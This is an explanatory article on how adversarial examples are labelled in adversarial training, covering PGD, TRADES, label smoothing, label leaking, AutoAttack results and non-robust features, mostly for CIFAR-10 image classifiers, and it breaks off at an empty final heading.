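# How adversarial examples are labelled, and what the labels do to adversarial training

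## Adversarial training and the labels it needs

Adversarial training is a way to train a machine learning model to resist inputs that someone has altered or written to make it fail. The model trains on such inputs, and each one needs a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the method is easiest to follow.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a slightly changed copy of an input that the model had classified correctly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) adds that the input must still resemble a valid one to a human. The best-known case comes from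 *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which shifting the colour values of a panda photograph by an amount too small to see caused the image classifier GoogLeNet to identify the animal as a gibbon.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples as the effect of many tiny changes adding up. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, and an attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε × m × n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so shifting each by 8/255, about 3% of the full range, raises the sum by about 96m. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be affected in the same way.

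### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, which most later work on images starts from:

min over θ of E[ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The input x is an image and y is its label in the dataset. The perturbation δ is a list of small numbers, one for each colour value, so x + δ is the altered image. The model f turns that image into a probability for each class. The loss L measures how badly those probabilities fit y. It is near zero when f gives y a probability close to 1, and it grows as that probability falls. "Max over δ" means choosing the perturbation with the largest loss among those whose size, ‖δ‖, is within the perturbation budget ε. E is the average over pairs of images and labels.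 "Min over θ" means adjusting the model's parameters θ, the numbers inside f that training can change, to make this average worst-case loss as small as possible.

The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, horse and truck. In work on CIFAR-10, "size" usually means the largest change to any single colour value, and the usual budget is 8/255. If the worst-case loss is small for every image, no attack within the budget can succeed, which is the guarantee Mądry and colleagues wanted. The formula keeps the label y fixed while the image x changes, although an attack can sometimes change the correct label too.

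Training needs a way to find δ. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, point out that the exact maximum is NP-hard to compute, so in practice everyone approximates it. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step, the fast gradient sign method. The usual choice now is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller ones:

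1. Start from a random δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to δ. For each colour value, its sign shows whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any change larger than ε (this is the "projection"), and return to step 2.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255. Ten steps in the same direction would reach 20/255, far over the budget, so the projection is needed to keep the perturbation within it. PGD can cut the accuracy of a network with ordinary training to 0%, according to *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023).

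Once PGD returns a perturbation δ, the training step treats it as a constant, computes the loss on x + δ, and updates θ to reduce that loss, just as ordinary training would on x. For the next batch, PGD computes new perturbations against the updated model. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes nine times as much compute as a regular one.

PGD could miss much worse perturbations. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

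### Measuring accuracy with and without an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack, so it depends on the attack as well as the model. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network whose robust accuracy was 71.08% against a 20-step PGD attack but only 60.63% against a stronger set of attacks.

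Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace such gaps partly to the loss. When a model gives the labelled class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so it stalls and the model looks robust. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one with a different loss; FAB, another gradient-based attack; and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model withstands all four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and 13 of them had robust accuracy over 10 points lower than the original papers reported.

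AutoAttack has since become the common measure of robustness. In 2024 the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 100%, while the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% under AutoAttack, a record at the time. In AutoAttack, Croce and Hein count an attack as successful when the model's answer differs from the label of the unaltered image, regardless of what the altered image looks like to a person.

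*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that longer adversarial training hurts robust accuracy on test data, whereas longer training rarely hurts test performance in ordinary deep learning. The paper named this effect robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy under a PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the training loss kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, it dropped from 37.3% to about 14.5%. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model that did best on held-out data. The cause is disputed, and *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) attributes the effect to wrong labels.

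### Hard and soft labels

The loss L is almost always cross-entropy, which compares two lists of probabilities: the model's prediction p and the label q.

L = −Σ q(k) log p(k), summed over all classes k

A hard label puts all its probability on one class. For an image of a cat, q is 1 for "cat" and 0 for the other nine classes of CIFAR-10, and the sum reduces to −log p(cat). A soft label spreads its probability over several classes.

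Label smoothing is the simplest recipe for a soft label. Szegedy and colleagues introduced it in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). It takes a share s of the probability away from the hard label and divides it equally among all K classes, including the labelled one:

q(labelled class) = 1 − s + s/K, and q(any other class) = s/K

With ten classes and s = 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. (The 2015 paper writes ε for this share, which has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) Three possible predictions for a picture of a cat show what the change does to the loss:

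| Prediction for "cat" | Prediction for each other class | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.991 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

With the hard label, more confidence in the labelled class always lowers the loss. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the prediction matches the label, so a prediction of 0.991 gives a higher loss than one of 0.82. For each class k, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score is p(k) − q(k), the predicted probability minus the label's probability, so training pushes the scores until the two match.

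Szegedy and colleagues wanted to curb overconfidence, and their method softens every label by the same amount, whatever the image shows. A sharp photograph of a cat and a blurred one that might be a dog both get 0.91 for cat. Other soft labels depend on the image. For example, if seven of ten people see a cat and three see a dog, the label can be 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

### One label with two jobs

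In the min-max objective, y appears once, but it does two jobs. PGD uses it to decide which way to push the image, and the training step then uses it as the target. With a separate symbol for each job, the procedure looks like this:

- Attack: find the δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), a), where a is the label that steers the attack.
- Training: adjust θ to reduce L(f(x + δ), t), where t is the target the model learns.

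Standard adversarial training sets both a and t to the original label, but they can differ. Gowal and colleagues tried a smoothed label for t while still using the hard label for the attack. This keeps the rule for perturbing images the same and changes only the training target. A targeted attack instead sets a to a wrong class and perturbs the image to lower the loss on that class, while t can remain the original label.

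TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, departs from the standard in both places. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), and its loss has two terms:

L(f(x), y) + β × KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the unaltered image, and only this term uses y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction for the altered image is from the prediction for the unaltered one. The weight β sets how much this divergence counts; *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses the originally recommended value of 6 for CIFAR-10. The attack maximises the same divergence. KL equals the cross-entropy between the two predictions minus a quantity that depends only on f(x), which stays fixed while PGD searches for δ. The attack is therefore in effect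 a cross-entropy attack that uses the model's own clean prediction as a soft label. The training step changes both predictions, so the soft label changes as the model trains.

Gowal and colleagues also tried changing only the attack, building it from the divergence, with no label from the dataset, while still training on the original label. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.80% to 48.53%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 88.21%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because ten repeats of the standard recipe had varied by only about 0.23 points in robust accuracy and 1.20 points in clean accuracy. A plausible explanation is that the attack makes training examples easier when the model already gets them wrong. If the model takes a cat for a dog, an attack based on its prediction pushes the image away from "dog", possibly back towards "cat".

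The reverse swap, using a hard label to guide the attack in TRADES, had a smaller effect. It raised robust accuracy from 51.91% to 52.76% on CIFAR-10 alone and lowered it from 59.45% to 58.98% when the training set included 500,000 extra images. Anyone claiming that a new label improves adversarial training therefore has to specify whether the label was used to guide the attack or to train the model on the resulting examples.

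### Who can supply the label

- The original dataset. The adversarial example receives a copy of the original label, its inherited label. Dong and colleagues call this the common practice. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described it in 2014 as a kind of active learning (a setting in which a model requests labels for new points) with the human replaced by a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".
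- The attack. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) alters the label together with the image, within a budget of its own, to raise the loss further. Label smoothing turns out to be a special case.
- The model in training. TRADES works this way, with the current prediction for the unaltered image as the target for the altered one.
- Another model. Its prediction becomes a pseudo-label, which training then treats as given. The 500,000 extra images in the experiments of Gowal and colleagues came without usable labels, and a separate classifier with no adversarial training provided them. That classifier saw only the unaltered images, so the adversarial examples still inherited their labels. Dong and colleagues go further and use the predictions of an adversarially trained model for the altered images themselves.
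- People. They look at the altered input and report what they see, its perceived class. Theory often assumes a labelling oracle, an idealised judge that gives every input its right class, and a group of people is the nearest practical substitute.

Human labelling is impractical during adversarial training. A standard run by Gowal and colleagues passes 200 times over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and makes a new adversarial example from each image on every pass, about ten million in all. People can label a fixed collection of adversarial examples, or a sample, but they can't keep up with examples that change with every update of the model.

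### From pixels to words

With images, a small budget gives a rough reason to copy the label, because a picture will usually show the same thing if no colour value changes by more than 3%. This reasoning doesn't apply to text. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never indistinguishable. In their example, replacing one word in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" makes the poet compare someone to a winter's day.

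PGD cannot be applied directly to text either, because words are discrete and cannot be changed by an amount as small as 2/255. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that searches among word substitutions instead. The attack picks a word, collects near-synonyms, discards those that a language model rates as unlikely in that context, and keeps the one that most raises the classifier's score for the wrong label. It then combines and mutates the best altered versions over several rounds, changing at most 20% of the words in a film review. In one review, it replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" and made two milder substitutions, which changed the classifier's label from negative to positive. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers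 matched the original label.

The 20% limit counts words, but one word can be enough to reverse a review. Attacks on text therefore need further conditions, which Morris and colleagues sort into four kinds: the meaning stays the same, the grammar stays correct, the characters overlap with the original, and a reader does not suspect tampering. Keeping the meaning the same does not always keep the label correct. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, warns that an adversarial example no longer serves its purpose when a substitution changes the correct output along with the model's output.

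Researchers can check whether an attack has changed a text's correct label by asking people. For *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people wrote word substitutions and fooled the classifier in about half of the cases. A separate group of crowdworkers then judged whether the sentiment of each text had changed, for both the human and the automated attacks.

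Many real attackers face even looser limits. Gilmer and colleagues rank attacks by how much freedom the attacker has, from unnoticeable changes to inputs with no constraint at all. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop or re-film the picture, since viewers will accept that as long as they can follow the fight. The altered video keeps the original's label. But a message written from scratch to get past a filter has no original to copy a label from, so a person has to label it.

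## The case for keeping the original label

Copying the original label is the default for small changes to images. Researchers keep the perturbation budget low so that the altered image still shows the same thing. If it does, the copied label is wrong only where the dataset was already wrong. Copying also requires no extra labelling work, which matters when one training run on CIFAR-10 makes about ten million adversarial examples. And a copied label does not depend on the model, whose prediction for the altered image the attack has just distorted.

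In some tasks the original label stays correct whatever the altered input looks like. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, describe a setting in which the classifier receives a corrupted copy of an input and has to name the class of the original. Road signs fit this description, because a stop sign covered in stickers is still a stop sign even if it looks like a speed limit sign.

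*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) cites human vision as evidence that classification can be both robust and accurate, since people label image datasets and small perturbations do not affect what they see.

### Distances between images

Copied labels could still contradict each other. If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog were less than 2ε apart, an image halfway between them would be within ε of both, and adversarial training could present it once as a cat and once as a dog. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked four datasets for such conflicts. For each training and test image, they searched for the closest training image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

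| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some ImageNet classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

On CIFAR-10, labels would conflict only if two differently labelled images were within 16/255 of each other, and the closest such pair is about 54/255 apart. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images (three of 73,257 examples in SVHN).

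Yang and colleagues also prove that such gaps allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that the classifier chooses the class with the nearest member. An unaltered cat image is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. If an attack moves it by less than r, it is still within r of the cat class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "cat". A model can therefore, in principle, fit all the inherited labels.

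Labels can be wrong even when they never conflict. Suppose the task is to sort people into minors and adults by age, and the dataset contains a minor aged 17.5 and an adult aged 30. With a budget of one year, the altered ages run from 16.5 to 18.5 and from 29 to 31, so the labels never conflict. But an age altered from 17.5 to 18.2 keeps the label "minor", even though someone aged 18.2 is an adult. We can't tell where the boundary lies from the 12.5-year gap between the two people.

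The same can happen with photographs. A small change may make an ambiguous cat look like a dog, even if the dataset has no similar picture of a dog. This measure of distance also easily produces large gaps, because it depends only on the colour value that differs most. Two photographs of the same cat could easily be as far apart as a photograph of a cat and one of a dog.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only existing images, and that the full range of possible images might contain closer pairs from different classes. They argue that such pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. But this argument applies to ordinary photographs. An attack searches for altered images, and a small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that some of these no longer belong to their original class.

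### Two definitions of robust error

Whether a model is wrong to classify the altered age of 18.2 as adult depends on the definition of a robust error. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares two definitions. Let h(x) be the model's answer for an input x and c(x) the correct answer. The "ball" around x is the set of all inputs z within the budget.

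- Constant in the ball: the model makes a robust error at x if h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in the ball. Every altered input keeps the original label.
- Exact in the ball: the model makes a robust error at x if h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in the ball. Every altered input has its own correct label.

Standard adversarial training and AutoAttack both use the constant label. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, which introduced TRADES, gives an example of how much the definitions can differ. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes as wide as the budget, alternately labelled negative and positive, so an attacker can move almost any point into a stripe of the other class.

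| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error, constant label | Robust error, exact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first two columns of figures come from the paper, and the last column follows from the exact definition. With a constant label, a classifier that ignores its input appears more robust than one that is always right.

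Gourdeau and colleagues give a similar example with parity functions, whose answer depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct answer, so even the correct function has a constant-label error of 100%. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers an attacker who can turn any input into any other, which is the extreme case. The best classifier under the constant-label definition then gives every input the same answer, while the best under the exact definition is still the correct function.

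The constant-label definition has the advantage of needing only the model and the dataset's label for x, while the exact definition needs a labelling oracle to supply the correct label of every altered input. The two definitions agree if altering an input within the budget never changes its correct label, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity". They consider this condition reasonable for images that still look alike to people, but they prefer the exact definition in general. The case for keeping the original label therefore depends on how often truth proximity fails within the usual budgets.

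### How TRADES passes on the label

Diochnos and colleagues also describe a definition that uses no correct labels, under which an attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer. TRADES relies on the same comparison. Its theory splits the constant-label robust error into the ordinary error on unaltered inputs and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. The loss has a term for each. Lowering the clean term (the cross-entropy on the unaltered image) reduces the ordinary error. Lowering the divergence term (β times the KL divergence between the predictions on the unaltered and altered images) pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

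Suppose the model gives an unaltered image of a cat probabilities of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", and the attack changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. The clean term is −log 0.7 = 0.36. The divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.6) = 0.184, which contributes 0.92 to the loss if β is 5. The total loss is 1.28.

Standard adversarial training would give a loss of −log 0.4 = 0.92 here, which would reach zero only if the model gave the altered image a probability of 1 for "cat". The divergence term reaches zero when the altered image gets the same probabilities as the original, 0.7 and 0.3, so an ambiguous image can stay ambiguous under attack.

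In TRADES, the altered image still gets its target from the unaltered one. If an attack actually turned the cat into a dog, TRADES would train the model to keep calling it mostly a cat. In the stripes example, a very small β leads to the classifier that is always correct, and a very large β leads to the one that always answers "positive".

The divergence term needs no label from the dataset, so it also works on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses a variant for such images in which the target for the altered image is the prediction that a separate model, with ordinary training, makes on the clean image.

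### The strongest recipes

In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, was still the 2024 model of Bartoldson and colleagues. It reaches 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. They trained it on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic images, using TRADES with a β of 5 and label smoothing of 0.1 applied only to the label in the clean term.

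Another entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to that trained model and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack better suited to the added operation lowers this to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure, which is not on the leaderboard, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, reaches 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. They also used TRADES, with a β of 3 and label smoothing of 0.4.

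The label settings seem to have contributed little to this result. When Wu and colleagues varied label smoothing between 0 and 0.4 on a smaller transformer, robust accuracy stayed between 70.52% and 71.07%. Changing the data made a much larger difference. The smaller model reached 56.85% under a PGD attack when trained on CIFAR-10 images alone, and 73.77% when trained on a mix of nine parts synthetic to one part original images. A larger network and longer training then raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%.

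Inherited labels have not stopped progress on this benchmark. But AutoAttack also scores predictions on altered images against the original labels, so a model that learned a wrong inherited label would be marked correct for predicting it.

TRADES results also depend on attack strength. The original paper reported 56.61% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, while RobustBench lists 53.08% under AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, notes that some TRADES settings cause gradient masking, in which the attack fails because the gradients are misleading, so a vulnerable model looks robust.

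### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training with inherited labels makes models less accurate on ordinary images. In the 2019 TRADES paper, a WideResNet (a common type of image classifier) had a clean accuracy of 95.29% with ordinary training. The paper lists 87.30% for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues and 84.92% for TRADES with a β of 6. Raising β from 1 to 5 on a smaller network increased robust accuracy from 44.68% to 50.64% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%.

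*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models had an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and trailed the ordinary ones by an average of 7.59 points. The gap was similar, at 7.92 points, for the 41 robust models with an exact match. The ten most robust models averaged 93.65%, while the best ordinary model reached 99.50%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the average gap to matched models was 17.47 points.

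Yang and colleagues attribute this loss of accuracy to the training methods, though wrong labels might explain part of it. In their experiments, standard adversarial training and TRADES both did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and improved its test accuracy with and without an attack.

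Robust accuracy can be low even when every label is correct. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* describes a family of problems in which no perturbation within the budget changes the correct label. For each problem, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy, and a learning algorithm can find a classifier with 100% clean accuracy. Yet any learning algorithm reaches less than 51% robust accuracy on average across the family. One easily learned feature always matches the label in unaltered data, but an attacker can change it. Other features determine the label even under attack, but the training data contain too little information to learn how.

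## Labels used or assigned by the attack

Standard adversarial training uses the original label both as the training target and to guide the attack. Guiding the attack with the correct label can undermine the training, because the model may be able to infer that label from the perturbation.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack, and found that the classifier was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. It correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 86.2% to 88.7% of images attacked with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. An attack should lower accuracy, so something in the attacked images was helping the model.

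"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" introduced the term "label leaking". By its definition, a label has leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it.

The perturbation that FGSM adds to an image can reveal the image's class. Suppose a linear model separates cats from dogs. For a cat, FGSM moves each colour value by ε in the direction that makes "dog" more likely, and that direction depends only on the sign of the value's weight. Every cat therefore receives the same pattern, and every dog receives its reverse. A network can then identify the class from the pattern without recognising the animal. The patterns are less uniform for deep networks, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that one-step attacks are still predictable enough for a model to recognise them.

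The effect disappeared when the attacks in both training and testing used the class that the model considered least likely. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. Labels had also leaked on 79 of 10,000 test images in an older MNIST classifier, but nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leaks prevented.

For testing, they recommend using the model's most likely class in the attack instead of the true label. Another option is to push the prediction for the altered image away from the prediction for the clean one, much as TRADES later did. But the most likely class worked badly in training. Under FGSM with a budget of 2/255, a model trained with it reached 43.2% accuracy, compared with 40.7% without adversarial training. Random and least likely classes gave about 73%, so they recommend those for training.

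A network can still score higher on adversarial images than on clean ones when the attack used in training ignores the true label. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step examples that targeted the least likely class. It scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% under FGSM with a maximum perturbation of 16/255. A multi-step attack limited to 4/255 cut its accuracy to 9.2%.

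Na and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. FGSM computes the gradient at the clean image and takes one large step along it. After adversarial training, the gradient a short distance away can point slightly the opposite way, so continuing in the original direction lowers the loss. This can happen even if the model has learned nothing about how perturbations encode labels. Higher accuracy under attack is therefore not enough to prove that labels have leaked, although the result doesn't rule out leaking in the original sense, because their test attack used the true label.

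### More steps and random starts

According to Kurakin and colleagues, label leaking also disappears with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues gained nothing from training on multi-step attacks, and their one-step training gave little protection against them. Under a multi-step attack of 16/255 towards the least likely class, their adversarially trained model had an accuracy of 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary model. A year later, Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work on smaller images with PGD. PGD training can safely use the true label to generate its attacks, which is why the standard recipe still does so.

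Multi-step attacks are slow, so researchers kept trying to repair the one-step version. Its typical failure is now called catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA*, accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a few epochs (passes over the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises quickly. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes this to the model overfitting to a trigger, as in a backdoor attack, where a planted pattern controls the model's answer. This explanation is close to the original idea of label leaking.

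One remedy for catastrophic overfitting is to add random noise before the single step. In some runs, it doesn't take much to avoid the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a control model trained with FGSM collapsed on one of three random seeds and reached 49.34% accuracy under AutoAttack on the other two. The best one-step method it compared reached 50.10%.

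### Choosing a target class

A targeted attack needs a wrong class as its target. The three common choices are a random class, the least likely class, and the most confusing class, which is the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. For an image of a cat, the least likely class might be "truck" and the most confusing class "dog".

In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang compared one-step training with different targets on CIFAR-10. Both test attacks in the table use the true label and a budget of 8/255.

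| Label steering the training attack | Random start | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | Seven-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| True label | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least likely class | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Least likely class | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Most confusing class | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| Most confusing class | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

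Without a random start, accuracy under the seven-step attack collapsed completely when training used the true label or the least likely class, but not when it used the most confusing class. With a random start, the true label did almost as well as the most confusing class, with 46.4% accuracy compared with 46.8%. The random start therefore mattered more than avoiding the true label.

The least likely class did worst because it gives a weak one-step attack. Against the model in the last row, an attack towards the least likely class left accuracy at 80.1%, compared with 63.9% for the most confusing class and 62.6% for the true label. One small step can hardly make a model classify a cat as a truck. With many steps, the same target is very effective, and Kurakin and colleagues used it to fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier more than 99% of the time.

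Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, also found that FGSM is stronger with the true label than with a random or least likely target. This held on CIFAR-100 for an ordinary network and for networks trained against each of the three attacks. They chose the true label for training, reasoning that a model needs strong attacks to become robust. But an attack's strength against a finished model is only indirect evidence of how well it works for training. Their FGSM-trained networks resisted examples made against the final model but failed on examples made against earlier versions of it. They concluded that networks trained this way learn to generate weak attacks against themselves, so they added examples made against saved earlier versions to the training.

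### Changing the label along with the image

Bilateral Adversarial Training attacks both the image and its training label. The image attack targets the most confusing class. The label attack moves some probability from the correct class to wrong classes, mostly those to which the model assigns the lowest probability, because they add most to the loss.

Let s be the probability taken from the correct class, and m the most confusing class. Each wrong class k receives

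q(k) = s × w(k) / (sum of w over all wrong classes), with w(k) = log( p(m) / p(k) ) + 0.01

where p is the model's prediction for the clean image. A second rule limits s by requiring the correct class to stay at least β times as probable as any other. With four classes and β = 9, a picture of a cat might get this label:

| Class | Model's prediction | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 0.74 | 0.860 |
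| Dog (most confusing) | 0.20 | 0.0003 |
| Horse | 0.05 | 0.044 |
| Truck | 0.01 | 0.096 |

The loss on the clean image rises from 0.30 with the hard label to 0.83 with the new one. The new label is an odd description of the picture because it gives "truck" far more weight than "dog", although the model gives "dog" the higher probability. If the model gives all wrong classes the same probability, the new label gives them equal weight, which is label smoothing.

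On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a one-step attack targeted at the most confusing class gave 43.4% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Spreading half of the label evenly over the wrong classes raised this to 53.3%, and the adversarial label raised it to 55.3%. So softening the label accounted for 9.9 points of the gain, and the choice of wrong classes for the other 2 points.

The gain also shrank under stronger attacks. Averaged over three models, the method led standard PGD training by 7.0 points under the 20-step attack (54.6% against 47.6%), but by only 3.6 points under a 200-step attack with a different loss (51.7% against 48.1%). On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, its accuracy fell from 14.9% under a 10-step attack to 4.0% under a 100-step attack. Wang and Zhang designed the method to make gradients small. Small gradients can stall an attack without making the model robust, as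 Croce and Hein showed when they introduced AutoAttack, which came after these 2018 results.

### Training on the attacker's target

The label can move even further from the original. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attacked images towards a wrong class and then used that class as the label:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, with no adversarial training.
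2. Pick a wrong target for each training image and run PGD until the classifier sees the target class. To a person, the image looks almost unchanged.
3. Label the altered image with the target class.
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone, again with ordinary training.
5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The target classes were either random or fixed. In the random version, each image got a class drawn at random, which could occasionally be the correct one. In the fixed version, the target was always the next class on the list, so all dogs were labelled "frog" and all cats "deer". To a person, practically every label in the fixed version is wrong.

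| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed target as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. The result for the fixed version is more surprising, because a classifier that learned to call anything dog-shaped a frog would get nearly every test image wrong. The classifier trained on that version labelled 43.7% of test images correctly and gave the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, only 16.2% of the time.

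Ilyas and colleagues explain the result with non-robust features. A feature here is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, so that it helps predict the label. It is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker changes each image within the budget. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse its relationship with the label.

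On this reading, the attack changes the non-robust features in an image of a dog to those of a frog and leaves the dog's visible shape alone. The label "frog" then matches these features but not the shape. The new classifier learns from these features, and it recognises frogs in the test set because real frogs have them too.

A control experiment that generated the attacks with an adversarially trained model supports this. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. With fixed targets, the new classifier gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time, so it had learned from the visible shapes. The attack's labels are informative only if the attacked model relies on features that a small change can reverse.

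### Objections and replies

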